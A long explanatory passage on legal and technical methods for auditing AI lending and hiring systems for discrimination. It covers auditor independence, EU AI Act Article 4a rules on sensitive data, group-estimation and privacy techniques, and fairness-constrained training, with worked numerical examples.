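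The statutes still apply even though federal agencies have pulled back from enforcing them. Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, in 1991, and workers and applicants can still sue under it. In 2015, the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. An employer or lender that stops testing because federal enforcement has weakened could therefore lack evidence if a private claimant or a state sues.

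*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a software vendor can also be liable. Derek Mobley alleged that Workday's screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed his claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of employers that had delegated part of their hiring to it. In May 2025 the court let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminate. But vendors, as well as their customers, may now have to defend the tools' results in court, and employers remain responsible for their own hiring even if the vendor is also liable.

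State rules differ in what they cover:

- **California.** Regulations in force since October 2025 apply existing employment discrimination law to automated decision systems and can reach vendors that act as an employer's agents. Employers must keep the relevant data for four years. Courts can consider the quality, scope and results of anti-bias testing, and how the employer responded, so testing can help a defence, while having done none can hurt it.
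- **Illinois.** Since January 2026, employers may not use AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, and may not use postcodes as a proxy for them. They must also tell workers and applicants when they use AI in employment decisions. The law does not require an outside audit.
- **Colorado.** The law that the legislature passed in 2024 covers lending as well as employment. It requires developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and leaves enforcement to the state attorney general. In 2025 the legislature postponed its start to June 30, 2026, to leave time for further changes, so a lender has to check the current text before relying on these duties.

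### Regulators and uninvited outsiders

Several European authorities may examine the lender. Its financial supervisor will usually enforce the AI Act, while a data protection authority enforces the GDPR. The authority that enforces the AI Act can demand the provider's documentation and data and, in limited circumstances, its source code. A national equality body can obtain documents through that authority, which must request them from the provider or deployer if necessary. For some systems built on general-purpose models, and for AI in very large online platforms, the Commission's AI Office enforces the Act instead. It can inspect premises, appoint independent auditors and order access to a system.

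Legal powers don't guarantee a good test. *Outsider Oversight* recounts that the US standards agency NIST tested facial recognition software for years but began measuring differences between demographic groups only after an outside audit known as Gender Shades. It then found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men.

Researchers and journalists can find problems that regulators miss, but they usually have no right of access and may face legal threats. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers studying how it delivers advertisements, and Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch. The facial recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups that had scrutinised it. An outsider who suspects a breach of the AI Act can complain to the authority that enforces it, which can then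 demand records.

### How a criterion audit works

A contracted auditor needs definite criteria to check a system against. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* proposes a "criterion audit", modelled on financial auditing, in which the auditor turns a law or standard into a published list of conditions and decides whether the system meets each one. The auditor must either have no contract with the company or work under strict safeguards against conflicts of interest.

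Suppose one criterion is an impact ratio of at least 0.8, with loan approval as the favourable outcome. The auditor first learns how the lender uses the model. The lender then submits its approval counts and explains how it assigned applicants to groups A and B. The auditor checks this evidence, perhaps by watching the lender's staff repeat the calculation, and finds a ratio of 0.76. The published report states that the model failed this criterion, gives the result for every other criterion and ends with an overall opinion.

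In this procedure the company runs the tests and the auditor checks them. The framework recommends this division because auditors who run their own tests may be less critical of them, and because it makes large audits cheaper. It acknowledges, however, that having auditors test directly may guard better against rubber-stamping. If the lender had left some refused applicants out of its data, an auditor who only repeated the calculation would reproduce the error. To find it, the auditor would need to trace the counts back to the original applications or test the model directly.

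Beyond the impact ratio, the framework's criteria for New York City's hiring-audit law require a risk assessment of the tool and an accountable person or team with influence over product changes. In one example, the risk assessment shows that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results. The auditor should then ask whether the company's impact ratio accounts for this, since a tool could select two groups equally often but show one of them mainly on later pages.

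A criterion audit cannot be stricter than the rules it checks against. If a law requires a company to publish an impact ratio but not to reduce a disparity, the company can pass without changing anything. The criterion audit framework comes from staff of BABL AI, a firm that sells such audits. They acknowledge that their business benefits if audits spread, but they also warn that clients can shop around for the auditor most likely to give a favourable opinion.

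### The case against auditors whom the client pays

The main objection to hired auditors is that a strict one may lose the client. *Outsider Oversight* reviews evidence from other industries that supports this concern. Car owners are less likely to return to emissions testing stations that fail their vehicles. Stations that can sell customers other services are also more likely to pass cars that exceed the limits. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient towards businesses they had inspected before.

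The strongest evidence comes from a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, in which auditors reported more accurately when a central fund, rather than the polluting firms, paid them. The trial also assigned auditors to plants at random and rechecked some of their readings, so it is better evidence for the combined changes than for the change in payment alone.

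Financial auditing shows how auditors can face conflicts of interest and how oversight can partly address them. Arthur Andersen earned both audit and consulting fees from the energy company Enron, which overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a public board to oversee the auditors of listed companies. Auditors that the board could inspect did better work than those it could not. One study found that the chance to sell other services lowered the quality of statutory audits but not of independent expert reports on takeovers. Regularly replacing the lead auditor can bring a fresh view, but it also loses knowledge of the client, which may matter when the audit covers a complex model.

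A weak audit can be worse than none if people trust it. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses "audit-washing" for audits that give false assurance about problematic or illegal practices. It cites a privacy assessment that Google submitted under a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. The assessment suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against Google in several cases during the same period, some of which suggested violations of wiretapping law. Such assessments test a company against its own goals rather than an outside standard.

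Independence alone doesn't make an audit effective. In 2020 the auditors Facebook had hired to review its civil rights record published a highly critical report. Facebook promised to adopt more of their proposals, but not all, and the auditors couldn't compel it to do more. The German Marshall Fund also faults the audit for lacking a predetermined standard, which left it unclear what passing or failing would have meant.

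### Proposed remedies

Accreditation can exclude unqualified auditors. *Outsider Oversight* found accreditation in every scheme it surveyed where the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. But an accredited auditor can still depend on a client's fees, so the paper also recommends that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay the auditor. The EU has adopted only part of this approach. Notified bodies must be independent of providers and carry liability insurance, according to the European Commission's *Article 31*, but a provider of biometric systems can usually choose its notified body. In Meta's settlement over housing advertisements, by contrast, a court approved the reviewer.

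Auditors also need a right of access. When the hiring-software company HireVue commissioned an audit, the auditor reviewed the documentation for only one of its assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. HireVue then required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading the report. A right of access would let an auditor of the lender's model see the original applications as well as a summary table, and a publication rule would stop the lender from hiding an unfavourable result.

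Standards have to be precise to make audit reports comparable. *Outsider Oversight* recommends asking whether a system violates a particular legal provision rather than whether it is biased. Public reporting would then let people compare lenders and more easily notice an auditor who never fails anyone.

Auditors also need oversight, and a board could recheck a sample of audits, punish auditors who break the rules and forbid all auditors to sell other services to the companies they audit. These remedies depend on each other. Publishing reports does little good if the auditor saw only what the company selected, and an auditor given full access may still achieve little if the company can replace auditors who use it.

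### What internal teams can do

The reply to these objections, as with built-in fairness, is that the people closest to the model see more and can act sooner. An internal team can examine the versions the developers rejected and the reasons for choosing a threshold. If it tested the lender's model on the 1,000 applications before any decisions went out, it could find the 0.76 ratio in time to change the threshold.

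An internal team can act on what it finds only if management allows it. *Outsider Oversight* describes how Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later became central to its business. Facebook reportedly suppressed its researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. Internal teams may also focus on problems that are easy to measure, or that worry customers and regulators more than the people the system judges.

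The lender can make test results harder to suppress by giving its internal team authority to delay a launch and requiring the team to keep records of every test, including failed ones. An outside auditor can then check those records against the original data and learn whether the lender knew about a disparity and released the model anyway.

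## Obtaining sensitive data lawfully for training and checking

Comparing groups A and B requires a record of each applicant's group. Most lenders have no record of applicants' ethnicity, and EU law usually prohibits them from creating one, even though they must not put an ethnic group at a disadvantage.

### Which attributes the law restricts

The GDPR bans the use of special category data, the personal data that EU law protects most strictly, unless an exception applies. EU directives against discrimination protect six characteristics. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2025) notes that four of them are also special category data: disability, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. The other two, age and sex, are not, so a lender that compares men with women needs only an ordinary legal basis. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling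 Algorithm* (2025) adds that the directives don't protect political opinions or trade union membership, which are special category data.

If A and B are ethnic groups, the lender needs an exception. Explicit consent is the obvious one, but van Bekkum argues that organisations often can't obtain it validly. Consent has to be freely given, and a loan applicant may fear that declining to answer will count against the application. Most other exceptions depend on an EU or national law that permits the use, and van Bekkum knew of no national law that permitted it for bias testing.

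Testing without sensitive data has limits, which van Bekkum illustrates with a case based on a real Dutch audit. A public agency looks for students who falsely claim to live away from home to get larger grants. Its system uses each student's type of education, age and distance from their parents' house. Together these might predict ethnic origin, and the agency can find out only by comparing them with the students' actual origins. Public statistics on each postcode are probably not a good substitute, because students with grants may differ from their neighbours. Some tools search for clusters of people with unusually bad results without using group labels. They can show an auditor where to look, but not whether a cluster consists mainly of one ethnic group.

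### What Article 4a permits

The EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, in force since July 27, 2026, lets the provider of a high-risk system "exceptionally" process special category data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. In EU case law, a measure is necessary only if no less intrusive one would achieve the aim effectively. Providers can use this exception now to prepare for the high-risk duties that start in December 2027.

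Article 4a sets six conditions. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns conditions like these into questions for a compliance check, and several steps in the right-hand column below follow from them.

| Condition | What the lender would have to do |
|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively | Try the alternatives, or explain why they would fail |
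| (b) Technical limits on reuse, and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures | Replace names with codes and keep the file apart from its lending and marketing systems |
| (c) Access only for authorised people with a duty of confidentiality | Name those people and document their access |
| (d) No transfer to other parties and no access by them | Log every access, so that it can detect unauthorised viewing or copying |
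| (e) Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Set the period in advance and log each deletion |
| (f) Written reasons why the data were strictly necessary | State the exact test and why other data would not have worked |

Condition (a) is partly circular, because a synthetic dataset can reproduce a gap between ethnic groups only if someone built it from real records that included ethnic origin, or from statistics about such records. Condition (e) causes difficulty when a model is retrained. If the lender deletes the data after correcting the 12-point gap, it has to collect the data again when it retrains the model a year later, and nobody can recheck the first test against the original records.

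The lender also can't use the data for other purposes. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) gives the example of an employer that collects sensitive data to correct bias in recruitment and then uses them for something else. This would breach both the AI Act and the GDPR, which limits an organisation's use of data to the purpose for which it collected them.

The permission in Article 4a(1) may cover only the search for bias in a provider's training, validation and testing data, because it refers to the provider's duty to examine those datasets for bias. Van Bekkum read the same reference in an earlier version of the rule to mean that a provider could not use sensitive data to look for bias beyond those datasets, such as bias that arises when someone uses the model in a new setting.

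Article 4a(2) fills much of this gap. It extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models, under the same six conditions. The bias must be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. A lender that uses its own model is a deployer, so it can rely on Article 4a(2) to test the decisions the model makes in practice. The extension would also help a company such as Breeze, a Dutch dating app. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights concluded in 2023 that Breeze could and should adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination. Dating apps are not high-risk systems, so the earlier rule gave Breeze no permission to use the data it needed.

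Article 4a(2) does not require anyone to look for bias. Another article requires providers of high-risk systems to do so, but a company that deploys someone else's system can choose not to test it for ethnic bias without breaching Article 4a(2). The company would still be liable under anti-discrimination law if the system discriminated.

Two EU data protection bodies had urged caution about the extension in a joint opinion in January 2026: the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions. They wanted lawmakers to keep the test of strict necessity, limit the scope clearly and require robust safeguards, according to National Law Review's *EDPB-EDPS Issue Joint Opinion on Simplifying AI Rule Implementation* (2026). CADE's *EU data protection bodies outline concerns ahead of Parliament debate*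 reports that they also recommended allowing such processing only where the risk of harm from bias is demonstrably serious. The final text keeps the strict necessity test but doesn't require the harm to be serious.

IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* lists the main objections to any exception of this kind: merely storing the data can threaten privacy and lead to stigma, organisations could abuse the permission, and having the data doesn't guarantee that they can build a non-discriminatory system. The counterargument is that without the data, organisations struggle to detect discrimination at all.

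### Whether an outside auditor may see the data

Condition (d) is a serious obstacle to third-party verification. It requires that special category data are "not transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties". Read literally, this stops the lender from sending its file to an audit firm or letting the firm's staff read it in the lender's offices.

An auditor that acts as the lender's processor might not count as an "other party", but Article 4a doesn't define the phrase. Processors should arguably be allowed access because the GDPR's definition of "third party" excludes them, and because a literal reading would also rule out the cloud companies that store many lenders' data. But lawmakers wrote "other parties" instead of the GDPR's defined term, and "otherwise accessed" is broad. The permission also applies only where strictly necessary, which favors a narrow reading of it.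 Until a court or regulator settles the question, a lender that gives its auditor the file takes a legal risk.

Processor status could also weaken the auditor's independence. The contract could limit the lender's instructions to storage and security and let the auditor choose its own tests. But the more the auditor decides for itself, the more it looks like a controller, and the harder it is to argue that it is not another party.

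The lender can avoid the problem by keeping the data in-house. The auditor writes the test, the lender's staff run it, and the auditor receives only totals, such as 300 approvals among 600 applicants in group A and 152 among 400 in group B. The auditor can compute the impact ratio from these totals, which don't normally identify anyone when the groups are this large. The auditor can also inspect the access logs, the deletion records and the written reasons for using the data.

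But an auditor who sees only totals can't tell whether the lender assigned people to the right groups. If the lender moved 20 refused applicants from group B to group A, the reported approval rates would be 40 percent for B and 48 percent for A. The impact ratio would rise from 0.76 to 0.83, and the model would seem to pass. Secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties compute a result without showing each other their data, could let an auditor check more. However, encrypted records may still count as data the lender has transmitted.

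### Ways to learn people's groups

Article 4a permits the use of sensitive data, but the lender still has to obtain it. It can ask applicants, estimate which groups they belong to, or work with an organisation that already has the information. Adding noise to the data or generating synthetic data helps the lender share what it has.

| Method | Main source of error | Privacy cost | Standing in the EU |
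|---|---|---|---|
| Asking people | Those who answer differ from those who don't | The lender stores real answers | Explicit consent if freely given, or Article 4a |
| Estimating from name and address | Wrong or vague estimates | The lender makes sensitive guesses about people who were never asked | Probably the same rules as for real answers |
| A third party that holds the attribute | Records that don't match | The third party learns who applied for a loan | The third party needs its own legal basis |
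| Adding random noise | Chance error, worst for small groups | Depends on the amount of noise | Lightly altered records may still be personal data |
| Synthetic data | Relationships that the generator failed to copy | Someone must first use real data | Building the generator needs a legal basis |

### Asking people

Self-reported data is usually the most accurate for those who provide it, but many people don't. LinkedIn has race and ethnicity data from a voluntary survey for only about 6 percent of its US members, according to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026). Respondents were also more likely to hold senior roles: 34.6 percent of white respondents and 33.4 percent of Black respondents did, compared with an estimated 23.3 and 21.9 percent in a random sample of US members.

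Missing answers can distort the impact ratio even if both groups respond in the same way. Suppose the lender asks applicants for their ethnic origin after its decision, and approved applicants are twice as likely to answer as refused ones. Among those who answer, the approval rate would be 67 percent in group A and 55 percent in group B. The lender would seem to pass the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.83. Asking everyone before the decision, on a separate form that the loan staff never see, avoids this distortion. If many answers are still missing, the auditor can report the range of possible impact ratios instead of a single figure.

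### Estimating group from name and address

In the United States, credit rules generally stop lenders from asking about race except for home loans, so lenders and researchers often estimate it. A common method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which began in research on health disparities. It combines two census tables, one showing the racial and ethnic make-up of people with each surname and the other showing where members of each group live. For a person with surname s in area g, the probability of belonging to group r is

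P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′),

where the sum runs over all groups r′.

Suppose 40 percent of people with an applicant's surname are in group B and 60 percent are in group A. Three in every 1,000 members of group B live in the applicant's postcode, compared with one in every 1,000 members of group A. Multiplying each group's surname share by its postcode rate gives 0.4 × 0.003 = 0.0012 for group B and 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0006 for group A. The probability that the applicant is in group B is therefore 0.0012/(0.0012 + 0.0006), or 67 percent.

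The BISG formula assumes that surname and location are unrelated within a group. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample: Asian Americans with the surname Kim may be especially common in the Koreatown district of Los Angeles. BISG also does worse for younger people. When LinkedIn compared versions of the method with its survey answers, adding first names barely helped. Dropping location slightly improved the overall fit but worsened estimates for smaller groups.

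BISG is hard to transfer to Europe. US agencies use a standard set of racial and ethnic categories, and the census publishes matching tables. Osoba and colleagues point out that in the EU the relevant divisions vary by country and can include migration status, religion, or Roma or African descent. Estimating ethnic origin would probably still fall under the rules on special category data. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that these rules cover information that reveals a sensitive trait only indirectly, such as the name of a person's partner.

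### How a poor estimate can hide a gap

Suppose the lender uses estimates to label each applicant A or B. Of those labelled A, 90 percent really are in group A, and of those labelled B, 80 percent really are in group B. If the errors have nothing to do with the lender's decisions, the approval rates appear as

labelled A: 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.38 = 0.488

labelled B: 0.8 × 0.38 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.404.

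Mixing the groups makes their rates more alike. The measured gap is only 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7 times the true gap, or 8.4 percentage points instead of 12. The measured impact ratio is 0.404/0.488 = 0.83 instead of 0.76, so a model that fails the four-fifths rule seems to pass. A larger audit set would not help, because the auditor would only measure the wrong ratio more precisely.

An auditor who knows how often the labels are right can reverse the calculation and recover the 12 points. But to find out how often they are right, the auditor needs a sample of people whose real groups are known, so estimates reduce the need for sensitive data but don't remove it.

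The correction also fails if the errors are related to the decisions. Group A applicants whom the lender mislabels as B may live in poorer areas, where it refuses more people. If it approved only 30 percent of them, while group A's overall rate stayed at 50 percent, the ratio would appear to be 0.70, worse than the true figure. An auditor therefore can't assume that an inaccurate estimate always favours the lender.

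Using probabilities instead of labels avoids forcing people into one group when their membership is uncertain. An applicant with a 67 percent chance of being in group B counts as 0.67 of a person in B and 0.33 in A. But uninformative probabilities can hide a gap in approval rates. If every applicant had a 40 percent chance of being in group B, both groups would appear to have an approval rate of 45.2 percent, and the impact ratio would be 1.

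### Leaving the attribute with a third party

The lender could also avoid holding the sensitive data at all. Michael Veale and Reuben Binns proposed in 2017 that a trusted third party could store people's protected attributes and use them to look for discrimination or help an organisation build a fairer model. If the third party were a statistical office, for example, the lender would send it a list of applicants and decisions, and the office would match the list to its own records and return approval totals for each group.

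The office holding the data has no stake in the result, so its totals are more credible than the lender's own. But people who have recently moved or changed their name may not match its records, and if they are more common in one group, the totals will be biased. The office also learns who applied for credit and whom the lender refused. Small groups also need protection, because a total of "0 approved out of 2" reveals both decisions.

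Condition (d) doesn't obviously block this arrangement, because the lender shares names and decisions, not ethnic origins. The lender still needs a legal basis for sharing them, and the third party needs one for holding and using the sensitive data. An office that collected ethnic data for national statistics may not be allowed to use it for a lender's audit. In a presentation, van Bekkum (2023) called the use of third parties "complex" and concluded that no perfect safeguard exists.

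Airbnb has used a version of this approach to measure whether hosts accept guests at different rates depending on their perceived race. An outside research partner estimates race, and encryption protects the data in the exchange. This arrangement reduces what Airbnb knows about individuals, but wrong estimates can still cause errors.

### How added noise affects small groups

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from a published result. An organisation adds random noise so that including or leaving out any one person changes the probability of each possible result by at most a factor of e^ε. A small ε gives strong privacy. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000, which on its own guarantees very little privacy.

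The simplest method is randomised response, which changes some people's recorded answers at random. With k possible groups, each person's recorded group is their true one with probability e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1), which is about three in four for two groups and ε = 1.1.

If the lender did this to its 1,000 applicants, the altered file would show on average 450 people in group B, 189 of them approved. An auditor who knows the odds of a change can work back to the true number of approvals in group B from the 452 approvals overall:

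(189 − 0.25 × 452)/(0.75 − 0.25) = 152.

The method is right on average, but the estimate from any single file can be far off. The noise alone gives group A's approval rate a 95 percent margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points either way. The margin is almost 7 points for the smaller group B and about 11 for the gap between them, which is nearly as large as the gap itself. The noise doesn't shrink with the group, so under strong privacy the people most at risk of being overlooked are also the hardest to check. In a file of 1,000 people, the estimated size of a group of 40 would have a margin of about 54 people either way, so an auditor could say nothing useful about its approval rate.

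### Synthetic audit data

A lender can also give the auditor invented records with the same statistical patterns as the real ones. In *P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025), the auditor first specifies the protected group and how many records it wants. The company runs its model on real cases, then either randomises the results or trains a generator to produce synthetic ones. The auditor receives a single dataset and never queries the model.

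An auditor without the company's data may test the wrong population. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues trained a model to predict income in California, where the true gap between the sexes was 0.01. When they measured the gap on people from other US states, the estimate was off by about 0.13 on average.

Their method's estimates were closer to the truth than those of an auditor who made up test cases, but two features of the experiments favoured it. The comparison auditor drew each characteristic uniformly at random, which a competent auditor would avoid. The main results also use ε = 10. By the paper's formula for randomised records, a yes/no answer then stays unchanged more than 99.99 percent of the time. The resulting file is nearly a copy of the real one, so a lender that sent it to an outside auditor could breach condition (d). As ε fell, the estimates became less accurate. The method also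 assumes that the company is honest, since the auditor can't check the records against the real model.

Synthetic data can hide almost all of a model's bias if the generator doesn't preserve the relevant patterns. In *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, Yuan and Wang (2025) ran several models on real and synthetic versions of three datasets. For one income model, the gap in positive predictions between women and men was 0.193 on the real data but 0.011 on the synthetic data. With the COMPAS data, the gap fell from 0.131 to 0.081. Yuan and Wang consider the synthetic data a good approximation because the differences between real and synthetic results, averaged over several measures, stayed below 0.1. But an auditor who relied on the synthetic data would have missed almost all of the income model's 19-point gap.

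A likely cause is that their generator preserves only some of the relationships between pairs of characteristics, chosen without regard to the fairness test. They report that the data become more accurate if the auditor sets the generator to preserve the link between group and outcome. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues preserve the links between group, true outcome and model decision. But a lender that knows which relationship the auditor needs could publish noisy totals for it instead. Synthetic records are more useful for exploring questions that weren't fixed in advance, but they are least reliable for those questions.

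In Yuan and Wang's approach, the auditor receives the real data, generates the synthetic version and then discards the originals. This shortens the time during which hackers could steal the real data from the auditor. However, giving the auditor the real data is a problem under Article 4a, unless the auditor does not count as an "other party".

### LinkedIn's system

LinkedIn combines several of these methods to test its AI systems for racial and ethnic bias in the United States. Two of its teams take part. The testing team prepares the race and ethnicity estimates, and the product team holds the results of the AI system under test, such as a score for each member. The system works as follows:

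1. The testing team uses BISG to give each member a probability for each of six racial and ethnic categories. It applies randomised response to the survey answers at ε = 4.5, which changes about 5 percent of them, and combines the two sources. It then slightly lowers probabilities above 0.825 by random amounts, so that nobody can spot a survey answer by its certainty.
2. The testing team encrypts the member IDs and the probabilities, sends them to the product team and deletes its readable copy.
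3. The product team encrypts the IDs a second time, shuffles the rows and sends them back.
4. The product team encrypts its own IDs and test results and sends those too. The testing team adds its encryption to these IDs. The order of the two encryptions makes no difference, so each member now has the same scrambled ID in both files. The testing team joins the files and deletes the IDs.
5. The testing team decrypts the probabilities, which no longer have IDs attached. It uses them to compute weighted totals of the test results, which stay encrypted throughout.
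6. The product team decrypts only the totals and divides them to get an average for each group.

For group j, that average is

μ(j) = Σ pᵢ(j) × vᵢ / Σ pᵢ(j),

where pᵢ(j) is the probability that member i belongs to the group and vᵢ is that member's test result. The encryption in step 5 allows addition and multiplication by known numbers but not division. The testing team therefore computes the two sums separately and multiplies both by the same random number. The product team can divide one by the other but can't see the original sums. To estimate the margin of error, the teams typically repeat the calculation on 1,000 random resamples.

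If both teams follow the procedure, neither sees a member's identity, race probabilities and test result together. LinkedIn deletes all data on individuals afterwards, and the encryption keys never leave the computer's working memory. Members can opt out, as Badrinarayanan and colleagues describe. The testing team does briefly hold probabilities linked to IDs in step 1, so the guarantee depends on that team deleting them. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that ε = 4.5 is fairly weak protection on its own, so they rely on combining it with encryption, deletion and internal rules, such as a minimum group size.

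LinkedIn reports results for two systems. For the first, which ranks members, LinkedIn compared Black, Hispanic and Native American members as one group with everyone else. In the top six positions, it found no sign that the system ranked members of either group too high or too low relative to members ranked near them. For the second, which recommends items to members, LinkedIn kept the six categories separate and found no statistically significant difference in recommendation quality.

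These results are weaker evidence of fairness than they may appear. Vague BISG estimates pull measured gaps towards zero, and the margins of error don't account for mistakes in the estimates. LinkedIn also treats a gap as significant only if the groups' confidence intervals don't overlap, although averages can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap slightly. In the second test, every group scored below 80 percent of the average for the full test data. Osoba and colleagues think this is probably because they had to leave out members abroad and in certain US states with stricter privacy laws, so the result may not hold for those members.

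The encrypted arithmetic seems sound, since the system's results on artificial data with known answers were within 0.0003 of the correct values. But during development, testing the exchange between the teams took at least ten times the resources needed to test comparable software run by one party. Because both teams work for LinkedIn, an outsider still has to trust the company to have tested the right model on the right members.

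## Training a model to meet a fairness measure

Once the lender has chosen a measure and a tolerance and has lawfully obtained data on people's groups, it can build in fairness at three points. It can change the training data (pre-processing), the training itself (in-processing) or how finished scores become decisions (post-processing). Standard methods at all three points use group membership during development, but they differ in whether the lender must also know each new applicant's group.

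| Point of intervention | What the developer changes | Is each new applicant's group needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The weights, labels or characteristics of past cases | Usually not, unless the method rewrites characteristics differently for each group |
| Training | The objective that the algorithm minimises | No |
| Decision thresholds | The score that each group needs for approval | Yes |

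Using a person's group in the decision itself can be unlawful. Suppose the lender approves group A applicants who score above 0.50 and group B applicants who score above 0.45. It then refuses a group A applicant with a score of 0.47 but would have approved the same person in group B. Lawyers call this direct discrimination in the EU and disparate treatment in the United States. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex in any part of a credit transaction. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

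EU law allows positive action to offset disadvantage only within narrow limits. If A and B are ethnic groups, separate thresholds also conflict with the deletion duty in Article 4a of the AI Act, because the lender would need every new applicant's ethnic origin for as long as the model is in use.

### Changing the data

Reweighting makes some past cases count more than others in training. Suppose the lender's past loans have the same make-up as its 1,000 applicants, so that 50 percent of group A, 30 percent of group B and 42 percent of all borrowers repaid. Each loan's weight is the share its type would have if group and repayment were unrelated, divided by its actual share:

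w(a, y) = P(G = a) × P(Y = y) / P(G = a, Y = y).

A repaid loan in group B counts as 0.4 × 0.42/0.12 = 1.40 loans, and a default counts as 0.83. In group A, a repaid loan counts as 0.84 and a default as 1.16. Both groups then have a weighted repayment rate of 42 percent, and the lender trains the model on the weighted loans as usual. The city of Amsterdam used reweighting on a model for screening welfare applications.

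Reweighting is simple and works with almost any learning algorithm, but it balances the training records rather than the model's decisions, so the model can still approve groups at different rates if they differ in income or credit history. In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) found that reweighting often left substantial disparity. They also tested relabelling, in which the developer trains an ordinary model, changes the labels of cases close to its decision boundary and trains again. Other methods frequently had lower error than relabelling at the same level of disparity.

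*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that altering data can destroy legitimate patterns that help prediction. Whether reweighting does this to the lender's data depends on why group B's recorded repayment rate is lower. If the records are accurate, reweighting teaches the model that group B repays more often than it does, and the model's scores for that group will be too high. If the records are biased, reweighting may correct the bias. The lender can't tell from the records alone whether they are accurate or biased.

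Biased records can also make a correction look more successful than it is. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), Sariola and colleagues equalised the groups' base rates in hiring data and obtained classifiers that seemed unbiased by the usual measures. When they corrected the biased labels in the test data, they still found a disparity of 10 percentage points. In some conditions, the measured discrimination changed direction.

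A lender that trains on synthetic data has more bias to correct, because the generator can add its own. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) compared all three points of intervention on synthetic data made with differential privacy. Pre-processing removed bias from the original data and much of the disparity that the generator had added. Reweighting lost less accuracy than the other pre-processing methods. Weaker privacy made the synthetic data more useful overall but barely changed how the pre-processing methods compared.

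### Constraining the training

In-processing puts the fairness measure into the training objective. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) describes one approach, which trains a second model to guess people's groups from the first model's outputs and trains the first to make those guesses fail. Agarwal and colleagues instead set an explicit limit on the disparity. Their "reductions" method turns fair training into a series of ordinary training runs, so it works with any learning algorithm that accepts weighted examples.

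For demographic parity, the method solves

minimise error(Q) subject to |s(a) − s| ≤ ε for every group a,

where s(a) is group a's selection rate and s is the rate for everyone. Q is a mixture of models, each with its own probability of making the decision.

The tolerance ε limits how far each group's rate can be from the overall rate. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) notes that the gap between two groups can be up to twice ε. With 600 people in group A and 400 in group B, B's distance from the overall rate is 0.6 times the gap, so the lender must set ε = 0.03 to keep the gap within five percentage points. With ε = 0.05, the gap could reach 8.3 points.

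The method also handles equal opportunity and equalised odds, but not predictive parity or calibration. Predictive parity depends only on the people the model approves, and that group changes whenever the model changes.

To enforce the constraints, the method gives each one a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as a price on breaking it. Each group has two constraints, one against a selection rate that is too high and one against a rate that is too low. The combined objective is

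L(Q, λ) = error(Q) + Σ λₖ × (vₖ − ε),

where vₖ is how far the group's rate lies from the overall rate in the direction that constraint k forbids. The algorithm looks for the mixture Q that makes L small even when the prices make it as large as possible, with the sum of the prices capped at B. It proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with equal prices. The prices for "too high" and "too low" cancel out, so the first model is an ordinary unconstrained one.
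2. It measures the model's selection rates and adds η × (vₖ − ε) to a running total θₖ for each constraint, where η sets the step size. The new price is λₖ = B × exp(θₖ)/(1 + Σ exp(θⱼ)), so prices rise fastest on the constraints that the model breaks most.
3. It converts the prices into a cost for approving each person in the training data and trains a new model on those costs.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 and averages the models and prices so far. It stops when neither a different mixture nor different prices could improve on the average by more than a small amount set in advance.

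Suppose that in one round the algorithm lowers the penalty for each approval in group B by 0.3, where an ordinary mistake has a penalty of 1. The adjustments must balance over the whole population, so the penalty for each approval in group A rises by 0.2 (0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6 × 0.2). In group B, the penalty is then 1.3 for wrongly refusing someone and 0.7 for wrongly approving someone. In group A, the penalties are 0.8 and 1.2. These penalties act like the weights in reweighting, but the algorithm keeps changing them until the decisions themselves meet the constraint.

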